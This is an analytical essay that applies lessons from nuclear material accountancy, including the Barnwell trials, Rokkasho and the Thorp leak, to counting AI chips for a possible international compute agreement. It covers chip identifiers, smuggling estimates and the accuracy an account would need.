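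A thief who replaced the stolen solution with an equal quantity of ordinary chemicals would defeat this check. Cipiti therefore proposes combining it with instruments that detect changes in the solution's composition. Direct plutonium measurements were less sensitive to slow losses in the first part of the plant, where workers cut up and dissolve the fuel. With errors of 1%, the model could detect the removal of 8 kg only if the thief took it within about 320 hours, or 13 days. Halving the errors extended this limit to 640 hours. Cipiti focused mainly on helping operators protect their own plants and did not address how international inspectors could authenticate all the data.

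### The Barnwell trials

The most direct early test took place at Barnwell, a large American reprocessing plant that never entered commercial service because the government turned against reprocessing in 1977. *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* (Cobb, Dayem and Baker, 1981) describes five experiments from 1980. In each, the operator circulated uranium solution, in place of plutonium, through the plant's purification equipment for about a week, starting with 400 to 500 kg of uranium. Staff deliberately removed some of the uranium, and analysts looked for the losses in data mostly from ordinary process-control instruments.

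In the third experiment, the analysts knew when the removals would happen. Staff took 5.2, 2.6, 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kg of uranium from a storage tank, one after another. Only the two largest removals triggered alarms. The analysts overestimated them, at 6.0 and 3.1 kg, because the readings from the tank's concentration instrument differed from the chemical analysis of the removed uranium.

In the fourth experiment, the accounting team did not know when the removals would happen. The running total for the area around the extraction columns rose during two slow removals and triggered highly significant alarms. A third group of alarms came from uranium that had gone into the waste without being measured. This was a real loss but not a planned removal, and the team could not tell the difference from the totals alone.

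In the fifth experiment, staff removed 21 kg over about 25 hours. The analysts estimated the loss at 24 kg and identified nearly the right period. A flowmeter had been giving trouble, so they calculated the flow from the falling level in the tank that fed the columns. Cobb and colleagues concluded that plants should have duplicate measurements and overlapping balance areas, so that analysts can locate a loss and continue working when an instrument fails.

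The team checked its estimates of the columns' contents by draining the columns at the end of two runs and measuring what was in them. The estimates were good to 5% to 25% for individual columns and about 10% for all four together. That was adequate for these trials, but errors in the column estimates can easily dominate a short balance. Beedgen (1988), in *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA*, analysed 19 five-hour balances around the four columns from a later run. He assumed errors of 20%, the low end of what the operator had reported. Sigma-MUF was about 8 kg of uranium, compared with only 30 kg flowing through in each period.

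One of the four tests he applied raised an alarm in the eighth period. After he averaged the column readings over five hours and corrected measurement errors in one of the columns, the alarm disappeared. A sensitive test can therefore help check the instruments, but someone has to find out which alarms the instruments caused.

The trials proved that NRTA could work in full-size equipment and detect losses within hours or days, but they did not test the hardest case, which is slow diversion of a small fraction of the material. The 21 kg was around 5% of the uranium in the loop and was removed in just over a day, whereas someone diverting 8 kg evenly over a year at Rokkasho would take 0.1% of the throughput. A week-long experiment also cannot show how instruments drift over a year or how inspectors respond after repeated false alarms.

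### Monthly at Tokai, every ten days at Rokkasho

Specialists studied NRTA at the Tokai reprocessing plant from 1978, but the plant did not adopt it until 1991. NRTA gave inspectors an earlier view of each month's MUF. Ehinger and Johnson report that the software was awkward to use and that its results needed regular interpretation and follow-up. The missing error estimates were a particular problem because analysts need them to calculate both residuals and thresholds.

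The operator also struggled to collect all the stock figures for a flowing process at the cut-off time, and inspectors had limited time to verify them. The remedy was to agree rules for choosing the cut-off time. The operator tried to have as much plutonium as possible in calibrated tanks and as little as possible in pipes, pumps and evaporators. Continuous monitoring of the tanks then helped inspectors follow the solution while they completed their checks.

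This makes the balance more accurate, but the operator also knows when the important measurement will happen. An operator with something to hide could prepare for it. Random samples and short-notice visits between balances reduce that risk, if the plant can accommodate them.

The sampling system at Rokkasho uses air pressure to carry sample bottles through tubes to the laboratory in a programmed sequence, and it can sample only a few vessels at a time. As a result, inspectors could not take enough random samples at one monthly cut-off to verify the stock. They planned checks about every ten days instead, each requiring fewer samples. They chose this interval as much because of the sampling system's limits as for statistical reasons. The system must also be programmed well in advance, which makes truly random sampling at short notice difficult.

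Japan worked hard to estimate the plutonium that inspectors could not sample. The operator built a scale model of the extraction system and used it to develop and test formulas for the contents of the columns. It built another scale model for the evaporator, where the volume and concentration keep changing. It also ran simulations to plan how staff would take inventory of the whole process. Even so, Ehinger and Johnson write that the sampling system could not provide the simultaneous measurements the IAEA needed.

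NRTA also requires the operator to declare its stock almost immediately, even if some figures come from process-control instruments rather than the laboratory. Inspectors can check those figures against later analyses, but they have to either use a less accurate balance at first or wait a few days for a better one. Nobody yet knows how often Rokkasho's balances would raise false alarms at full production.

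### The leak at Thorp

On 20 April 2005, staff at Sellafield's Thorp plant discovered that a pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed cell. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* reports that the leak had lasted at least eight months and released 83,000 litres, three and a half times the capacity of the tank the liquid was meant for. Some accounts say the liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* gives the British safety regulator's figure of around 160 kg, or twenty significant quantities. The liquid stayed inside the steel-lined cell, and the operator later recovered it.

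Thorp already used frequent balances. According to Cipiti, the plant used "windows of opportunity" to determine its complete inventory from time to time. But the broken pipe led into the accountancy tank, where the plant made its first accurate measurement of plutonium. Conventional accounting starts the balance for the chemical process at that tank, and Thorp's frequent balances probably started there too. Plutonium that leaked out before the tank would never have been recorded as a receipt, so those balances could have shown nothing missing while 160 kg lay on the floor.

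The loss would instead have appeared as a shipper-receiver difference, which is less precise but covers the part of the plant where the leak occurred. Accountancy calculations in April 2005 eventually revealed the problem by finding a discrepancy between what had gone into the plant and what had come out. Thorp is therefore good evidence that frequent balances detect losses only inside the area they cover, though it does little to undermine the statistics of NRTA.

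There were also warnings outside the accounts. The leak had begun before 28 August 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. According to a US Department of Energy summary, investigators believed the pipe had a major break around 15 January 2005, because records showed rapid rises in the cell's temperature and in the level of liquid in its sump, the low point where leaks collect. The operator's board of inquiry blamed a culture of complacency. Nuclear Engineering International's report on the board's findings says more than a month passed between the first clear signals and the shutdown. Staff might have recognised the leak some seven months sooner if they had questioned abnormal results and followed the sampling procedures.

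## Whether chips are counted or measured

Operators measure plutonium because they cannot count it. AI chips are separate objects with their own identifiers, so anyone with access to a data centre can count them, and an honest count has no measurement error. The standard error of the difference between the records and the count would be zero whether a site held a thousand chips or a million. Growth in throughput, which makes Rokkasho so hard to verify, would not matter. A chip account would work like the IAEA's item accounting, where any nonzero difference calls for investigation. If this is right, most of the statistics that nuclear inspectors rely on do not apply to chips.

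People counting chips sometimes skip a rack or scan one twice. A second count will usually correct these mistakes, whereas measuring again with a biased instrument repeats the same error.

Inspectors can also use identifiers to detect swaps that a count would miss. Suppose a site should have 1,000 registered chips, and someone replaces three with unregistered ones. The total is still right, but an inspector who compares the identifiers with the register will find three chips missing and three that don't belong. Plutonium solution has no such label, so a thief who replaces it with ordinary chemicals can defeat a check on volume.

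### The identifier in the silicon

In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya describes an industry-standard identifier called the electronic chip ID. Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, each holding many dies, the pieces that carry the circuits. While testing the wafer, the factory blows a pattern of tiny fuses in each die. The pattern typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, so no two dies should have the same ID.

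An inspector reads the ID by connecting an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board. The tools are cheap and the chip's package can stay closed, but the inspector needs access to the board.

Nobody can restore a blown fuse, but a smuggler could spoil an ID by blowing more of them. The registered owner would still be one chip short, and whoever held the spoiled chip would have trouble explaining it. To write an ID of their choice, smugglers would have to open the package, rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam and reseal the chip. Cankaya thinks a laboratory could detect this, perhaps from traces of acid, although he found no published demonstration of that test.

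He also quotes a comparison between chip IDs and the serial numbers on banknotes. Forgers can copy serial numbers, so inspectors would need some assurance that the device on the board is the chip the ID belongs to.

An agreement would also have to define what counts as one chip. The ID belongs to the die, and each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains two dies. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive was counting dies when he spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which meant 3 million chips. Two accurate registries could therefore differ by a factor of two if one counted dies and the other counted chips.

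### A fingerprint of the factory's list

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, presumably has a list of the IDs. Cankaya infers this from normal industry practice, not from a statement by the company. He wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment to the list, which would let anyone check later whether it had been altered, while keeping its contents secret.

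The proposal uses a Merkle tree. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the record. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, the root. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without revealing the size of the batch. To prove later that a particular chip was on the list, TSMC would disclose that chip's record and the other hashes needed to recalculate the root, about 20 for a list of a million chips. A public log of website certificates uses the same structure and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

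Cankaya argues for acting early because governments could come to dispute production records. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing details of the company's 2-nanometre process. An insider who can copy trade secrets might also be able to delete chips from a database. If the root was already public, the deletion would be detectable.

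A commitment proves that the list has not changed since publication, but the list may have been incomplete from the start. Cankaya considers this far-fetched, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it. This argument is reasonable for chips that already exist, but weaker for chips that a factory makes once an agreement is expected. It also doesn't cover chips from other manufacturers, including those that China makes itself.

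The list would also include IDs of dies that never became part of a working chip, because the factory writes the IDs before packaging and some dies fail later. Unless someone records these failures, breakage in packaging could become as convenient an excuse for a missing chip as holdup is for missing plutonium.

Even a perfect list of the chips produced would not show where they went. Cankaya points to a tracking scheme that Zhang and Guin proposed in 2019, in which each company in the supply chain adds its digital signature to a chip's ID when it passes the chip on.

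### Estimating a stock without the list

Outsiders have neither TSMC's list nor access to every data centre, so they infer the number of chips from something else:

chips = revenue ÷ average price

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

chips = customs value ÷ value per chip

Yield is the share of dies that work. In each case the estimator converts a bulk quantity into a number of chips, much as a plant operator multiplies the volume of a solution by its concentration. Any error in the conversion factor is therefore systematic.

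In its sales database, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales mainly from revenue and prices, Google's from a cost model, Amazon's from a company disclosure and Huawei's from analysts' estimates. It says most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median. The interval for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024 was narrower, at 676,000 to 930,000 around an estimate of 791,000. For Google's TPU v5e in the same quarter, the estimate was 358,000, with an interval of 216,000 to 535,000. The interval for Huawei's Ascend 910B is proportionally about as narrow as Nvidia's, at 87,500 to 125,000 around an estimate of 100,000, but Epoch AI calls its Huawei intervals "relatively unprincipled" in a database note and warns readers not to take them too literally.

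Epoch AI's revenue model put Nvidia's total chip count only about 2% too low, because two larger errors partly offset each other. It undercounted Blackwell chips by about 460,000 and overcounted the older Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100), estimating 4.3 million against the 4 million that Nvidia disclosed. The model may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. A Blackwell chip has roughly 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, so the errors offset each other less when the total is measured in H100-equivalents, and the estimate is then about 7% too low.

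Suppose an estimate of a whole country's chip stock were uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and inspectors could count every chip the country showed them. With a 5% false alarm rate, they would raise an alarm only if the estimate was more than 1.5 times the count. They would have a 95% chance of raising one if the true stock was 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times the count. A country with a million chips would therefore have to hide about 556,000 of them, more than half, before inspectors had that chance of raising an alarm. At Rokkasho, the equivalent figure is about 3% of a year's plutonium, even under the old 1% standard.

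A national total might be more accurate than the estimate for a single type of chip because independent errors partly cancel, though an error in a shared assumption about prices would not. The intervals also rest on a good deal of judgement, so they are not equivalent to the tested error rates behind the IAEA's target values.

Manufacturing estimates offer a partial check on chip counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory from 2024 to 2025. It starts from estimated chip volumes, allows for production delays, inventory and write-downs, and calculates how much of each component those chips needed. An estimate that required more than the world's factories could supply would have to be wrong. The check is much less sensitive to small amounts of hidden production, mainly because outsiders don't know the yield. If a factory processes 100,000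 wafers with 60 dies each, a 70% yield gives 4.2 million good dies and a 75% yield gives 4.5 million. An outsider who could not tell which yield was correct could not rule out 300,000 undeclared dies.

### Following chips through customs

Sales figures give little indication of where chips end up. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database that estimates this from customs records and domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The method exploits the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The same report puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. It puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips, nearly twice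 its share of capacity, because so many of its chips are less powerful.

The packaging bottleneck makes Taiwan a good place to start a chip account, like the first measuring tank in a reprocessing plant. Chips are harder to track after that. AEI's *How does semiconductor trade work* notes that chips installed in devices cross borders as phones or computers, and that manufacturers often make a chip in one country and package it in another. Customs value is also a poor guide to the number of AI chips when a category covers many kinds of computer. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in a single month, up from $402 million a year earlier. The increase could have come from new data centres in Malaysia or a new smuggling route, and the export figures did not show which.

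Comparing two countries' records can be more informative. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. The gap is a shipper-receiver difference, but the receiver recorded more than the sender, which is the opposite of a loss in transit. That would make sense if exporters had to deceive Malaysian officials but had less reason to deceive Chinese ones. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so investigators can use the gap as a lead but not as a count of smuggled chips.

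### The chip balance

A country's chip account, starting from its first chip, would look like this:

chip inventory difference = produced − scrapped − exported + imported − retired − found

For a shorter period, the opening stock goes on the right-hand side as well. If inspectors have a complete register, every term is a list of IDs and the difference is a list of missing ones. If they have only estimates, each term has its own likely errors:

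| Term | What is likely to go wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | Wrong assumption about average yield | Systematic |
| Produced | Yield varies from batch to batch | Random |
| Scrapped | No record of dies that fail in packaging, or of faulty chips that customers return | Omission |
| Exported | Resale abroad without a declaration | Omission |
| Imported | Wrong value per chip, or a customs category that is too broad | Systematic |
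| Imported | Smuggled chips | Omission |
| Retired | Owners discard old chips without reporting it | Omission |
| Found | Chips in warehouses or at undisclosed sites | Omission |

Random errors matter least, because variations in yield mostly average out over thousands of batches. Some timing errors also cancel out, such as when a shipment is recorded in the wrong quarter. But error estimates don't account for omissions, because they cover only recorded entries. Smuggling in more chips doesn't widen the interval around recorded imports, just as plutonium collecting in a glovebox doesn't increase sigma-MUF.

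Omissions from the records can make the count of chips lower or higher than the recorded total. Unrecorded exports and retirements make chips seem to be missing. Smuggled imports make the count too high if inspectors find them. If the owner hides them well, they appear in neither the records nor the count, and the two totals still match.

Epoch AI does not deduct retired chips from its totals, on the grounds that they make little difference to a stock growing so fast. The omission would matter more for an inspection. Epoch's database contains about 900,000 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, sold in 2022 and 2023. If owners had thrown away a quarter of them without telling anyone, the world's computing capacity would have fallen by only about 70,000 H100-equivalents, but an inspector would be unable to account for 225,000 chips.

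Warehouse stock could be larger still. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An estimate based on deliveries might include them, while a survey of working data centres would not. The total for China would also depend on whether it included Hong Kong. Surveys can also be incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes its data on verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because coverage is limited and little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

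### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Something close to a real chip balance exists for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that buys Nvidia servers and rents them to Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000. The chip inventory difference was about 50,000, or 37% of the imports.

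Nvidia later visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, though it did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

The warehouse explanation is plausible, as was the explanation at Tokai that plutonium was held up in the gloveboxes. But Tokai's operator recovered the plutonium and published the remaining difference. Nvidia has published neither a revised count nor a list of IDs, so outsiders have to take the word of a company that was auditing one of its own large customers.

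Each of these chips presumably had an ID, and the company that sold them ran the audit. Even so, the result became public as a number of servers and racks "equivalent to" some 86,000 chips. An inspection is item accounting only if someone reads the IDs, compares them with a list and lets others check the comparison.

### How many chips never appear in the books

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how large the omissions are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's, which implies a world stock of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents.

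Epoch AI made one estimate from the places where chips leave legal trade and another from the places where they go on sale in China. For the diversion estimate, it collected allegations from indictments and news reports, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of these chips, with about 80,000 linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, and the 50,000 that Nvidia had not found linked to Megaspeed. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for reports that might be false or exaggerated and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

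The result depends heavily on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of diverted capacity, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result varies eightfold across that range, and better data on prices or production would not narrow the range.

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each generally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also allowed for chips that never pass through a dealer, about 18% of the total in its central case. The median estimate was about 700,000. Epoch AI then blended its two estimates, which produced a narrower interval than either had alone. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent,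 but both draw on investigative journalism and share some cases.

Two other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the method of multiplying the number of dealers by volume and applied it to 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk projected their result through 2025. The table gives medians and 90% intervals in thousands, as Epoch AI reports them.

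| Estimate | Period | Chips, thousands | H100-equivalents, thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136 (17–772) | 103 (13–599) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169 (66–440) | 159 (64–419) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378 (191–1,012) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466 (211–1,086) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. The units are also easy to mix up. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, which could be Epoch AI's number of chips or ChinaTalk's number of H100-equivalents.

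Evidence from documents is firmer but covers far less. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and thinks its totals almost certainly understate the problem. By comparison, the Supermicro case alone involves allegations about $2.5 billion of servers.

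These omissions are probably larger than the errors in counting China's legal chips. Epoch AI puts the alleged smuggling cases, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, at about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, so the legal stock was around 1.2 million. If the 90% interval for that stock extended by a factor of 1.5 either way, one standard error would be about 300,000, less than half the median estimate for smuggling. An error at the edge of the interval could reach 600,000, which is closer to the smuggling estimate. But leaving out smuggled chips always makes the total too low, while a miscount of legal chips can go either way.

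By November 2026, Grunewald thought that smuggled chips, together with those that Chinese companies used remotely, probably made up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. He reports that one woman with links to Megaspeed allegedly helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to two people who know her, although some of these chips may also be counted in other cases. Even a perfect chip balance would not reveal remote use, because it would correctly record chips rented to a Chinese company in Malaysia as being in Malaysia. Such rentals are generally legal. An agreement that limited a country's computing capacity would therefore need records of who uses the chips as well as where they are.

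One way to look for unrecorded chips is to estimate how much computing capacity is in use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares an estimate of supply with an estimate of demand, which is based on how much capacity Chinese companies need to train and run their models. If demand far exceeded supply, that would suggest some chips were unrecorded. But the demand estimate depends on assumptions about how efficiently the companies use their hardware, so the comparison can reveal only a large gap.

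### Registered chips and older ones

Outside estimates of chip stocks have much the same problems as nuclear material accounting. The error grows with the number of chips, repeated estimates share the same bias, and the stated interval leaves out anything nobody recorded. If anything, the chip estimates are less reliable, because plutonium operators measure their own material and outside estimators usually can't measure the chips themselves.

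The nuclear precedent mostly doesn't apply to chips that a manufacturer registers individually and inspectors can later identify. Each missing ID corresponds to a specific chip with a last known owner, and adding another million chips to the register doesn't make it harder to notice. An agreement would therefore not need to allow for unexplained differences in the count of these chips on statistical grounds, although it would need to allow time to correct clerical errors.

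The chips that exist when registration begins are in between. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued and every new chip went into the register, the older chips would make up about 40% of world capacity after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But their number would fall only as they wore out, which Epoch AI thinks takes three to six years. A 5% uncertainty in a starting stock of 22 million H100-equivalents is 1.1 million, more than the median estimate of everything smuggled to China through 2025. Each year's delay in starting registration would multiply that uncertainty by about 2.5 at the current rate of growth.

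TSMC's archive could replace the estimate for much of this older stock with a list of individual chips. If the company has kept the IDs, inspectors could read the IDs of the chips that owners declare and remove them from the list. The remaining chips would include discarded, warehoused and smuggled ones, and inspectors would still have to work out which were which. But they would be looking for specific chips, whereas the operators at Tokai and Sellafield knew only how many kilograms of material were unaccounted for.

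The register would not reveal a chip that was never entered in it. If a factory made chips off the books, no IDs would be missing and the balance would still be exactly zero.

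## How many missing chips would matter

With a complete register, inspectors could identify the missing chips, but the parties to an agreement would still have to decide how many missing chips were dangerous. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kg. The equivalent for chips would be a quantity of concern, the number of missing chips that inspectors must be able to detect. Governments have not settled on one, and published proposals imply numbers that differ by a factor of thousands.

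The number means little without a length of time, because a small cluster can do the same training as a large one if it runs for longer:

chips needed = operations in the training run ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds available)

At its peak, an H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves half that speed, each chip performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations a year. The table applies this rate to two training runs. One uses 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which the draft treaty on superintelligence would ban training. The other uses 5 × 10²⁶, Epoch AI's estimate for training xAI's Grok 4 model, the largest known run on Epoch's list.

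| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 4 months |

### Sixteen chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the strictest candidate limit, a ban on clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The limit is low enough that a banned training run on a permitted cluster would take years. It would affect few ordinary people, because very few own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. The draft agreement counts separate machines as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task. It also caps the cluster's memory, to make it harder to split one training run among many small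 clusters.

Sixteen chips is a reasonable limit for a single cluster but a poor quantity of concern for a whole country. A country could lawfully have any number of 16-chip clusters. A hundred of them would hold 1,600 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks if someone found a way to use them together. Inspectors who found 1,600 chips missing could not tell whether they were in one hall or a hundred offices. If 16 missing chips counted as a violation, a country with 10 million chips would have to account for them with a standard error of about five chips.

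The draft's ban on training above 10²⁴ operations gives a more useful number. A cheat would need 64 chips for a year, or about 780 for a month, to reach that limit. The draft also sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. Sixteen chips could pass that in about five months, so the cluster limit may not be strict enough to prevent banned further training.

The drafters chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Developers have already exceeded these limits without disaster. According to the draft, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. But the limits also have to allow for better algorithms, which could produce a much more capable model from the same amount of training.

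### A frontier training run

An agreement could instead set the quantity of concern at the number of chips needed to train a model as large as the best ones. For Grok 4, that is about 117,000 H100s running for 100 days. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and according to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a frontier training run in mid-2026 would have needed nearly 600,000 H100s for 100 days.

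Governments could at least agree on what this threshold means, since they can see what models of that size do. It would also be easier to meet. A few mislaid racks could not explain a gap of 100,000 chips, so inspectors would spend less time on trivial discrepancies.

But the size of the largest training run mostly reflects what companies can afford, and it is a poor guide to where the danger begins. A cheat may not need to train a model from scratch. It could improve a stolen or openly published model with far less computation. It could also use the missing chips to run many copies of a capable model, for instance to do AI research. The superintelligence treaty proposal acknowledges that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A hidden project with 10,000 chips would need three years to repeat Grok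 4's training, but it could start running a stolen model on the first day.

### A share of the other side's chips

A looser standard compares the number of missing chips with the number everyone else has. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, in which the United States and China move nearly all their chips into data centres that both can inspect. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Even if a government had hidden all of the other 1.5% and was using them to train a military AI, the forecasters calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

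The reasoning is that AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so a project with very little of it should fall behind the declared ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, defends this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant data centres could do it in months, and people should be even more worried about having no agreement.

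This is a good argument for wanting an agreement, but a weaker one for tolerating 1.5%. The agreement would hold back the declared projects while the hidden one went as fast as it could. The hidden project could also copy any algorithms the declared ones published, which would make up for some of its shortage of hardware.

The superintelligence draft rejects measuring missing chips as a share of the total, on the grounds that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. In a stock of 10 million, 1.5% is 150,000 chips, which could match Grok 4's training in 11 weeks. The AI Futures Project expects about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that is 3 million. Even a 1.5% limit could be difficult to meet. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 already make up about 3% of the world's computing capacity, although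 a Chinese government that joined an agreement in good faith could declare them.

The parties would also have to agree on whose stock the share is measured against. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts American computing power at 9 to 12 times China's. Suppose the United States has 10 million chips and China has 1 million. If each could lose track of 1% of its own chips, the American allowance would be 100,000, or a tenth of China's stock, while China's would be 10,000.

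Basing the allowance on the rival's stock reverses these numbers. China could then lose track of 100,000 chips, but the United States only 10,000. Under the accuracy test from the nuclear case, China could tolerate a standard error of 3% in its account, while the United States would need 0.03%. This rule makes some strategic sense because it limits the advantage either side could gain, but it is hard to imagine American negotiators accepting it.

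### How accurate the account would have to be

Suppose a country declares 10 million chips, all H100s for simplicity. As with plutonium, a 95% chance of detection with a 5% false alarm rate requires a standard error no larger than the quantity of concern divided by 3.29.

| Quantity of concern | Share of 10 million | Largest standard error, chips | Largest standard error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 30,400 | 0.3 |
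| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3,040 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 304 | 0.003 |

The middle row matches Rokkasho, because 10,000 chips in 10 million is the same ratio as 8 kg of plutonium in 8,000 kg. Both accounts would need to be accurate to 0.03%. Estimates of the accuracy a large reprocessing plant can achieve range from about 0.2% to 1%, an error 7 to 33 times too large.

Outside estimates of chip stocks are much less precise. Judging by Epoch AI's intervals, their standard error is typically about 25%, or 2.5 million chips in this example. The country would have to hide 8.2 million chips on top of the 10 million it declared for inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing. The actual number would be higher, because this calculation ignores that the error grows with the true stock. If the country hid 100,000 chips, the chance of an alarm would be 5.4%, compared with 5% if it hid none.

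Intelligence agencies might do better, since they can intercept messages and recruit insiders. If an agency could be 90% sure that its figure was within 5% of the truth, its standard error would be about 3%, and it could reliably detect a million hidden chips. That would be a big improvement on public estimates and enough to expose large-scale cheating, but a million chips is still a hundred times the middle quantity of concern.

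Ordinary bookkeeping mistakes can be just as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category in its database of chip owners, which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. Epoch AI corrected the figures and no harm followed. In a treaty account, the same mistake would have made it look as if ten times the largest quantity of concern in the table had gone missing.

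These percentages apply only to chips whose number is still estimated, not to registered chips that inspectors can identify. If 8 million of the 10 million chips were in the register and the other 2 million were older chips whose number was uncertain, the estimate of the older chips would need a standard error of 1.5% if the quantity of concern were 100,000 chips, or 0.15% if it were 10,000. Inspectors who knew the older stock only to within 25% could still miss 1.6 million chips.

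### If most of the chips had to go

Uncounted chips would matter more under some deals. In one of the simplest, each side destroys a fixed share of its chips once AI reaches an agreed level of ability. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is in pieces far more easily than they can check what a working chip is computing. But the destroyed chips could have done useful work, including research on AI safety.

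Suppose the deal is to destroy 90% of the stock, but 5% of the chips were never counted. The intended remainder is 10%. Adding the uncounted 5% gives 15%, half as much again as intended. The exact figure is slightly lower, because the 10% that the owner may keep is 10% of the counted chips only. If f is the share of counted chips that the owner destroys and u is the share of the true stock that inspectors missed, then

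surviving share = (1 − f)(1 − u) + u

With u at 5%, the result depends strongly on how deep the cut is:

| Share to destroy | Intended survivors | Actual survivors | Excess over intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% |

Missing 5% of the chips is a minor problem in the first row but would make the deal fail in the last. For a 90% cut, inspectors could miss only 1.1% of the stock and still keep the excess below a tenth. If they missed 5%, the chips nobody is watching would go from one in twenty of the owner's chips before the cut to about one in three afterwards.

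The effect is worse when one side starts with far more chips. If the United States had 10 million chips and China 1 million, a 90% cut would leave China with 100,000. An uncounted 5% of the American stock would be 500,000 chips, or five times what China had left. China would have good reason to demand a much more accurate count of American chips before destroying any of its own.

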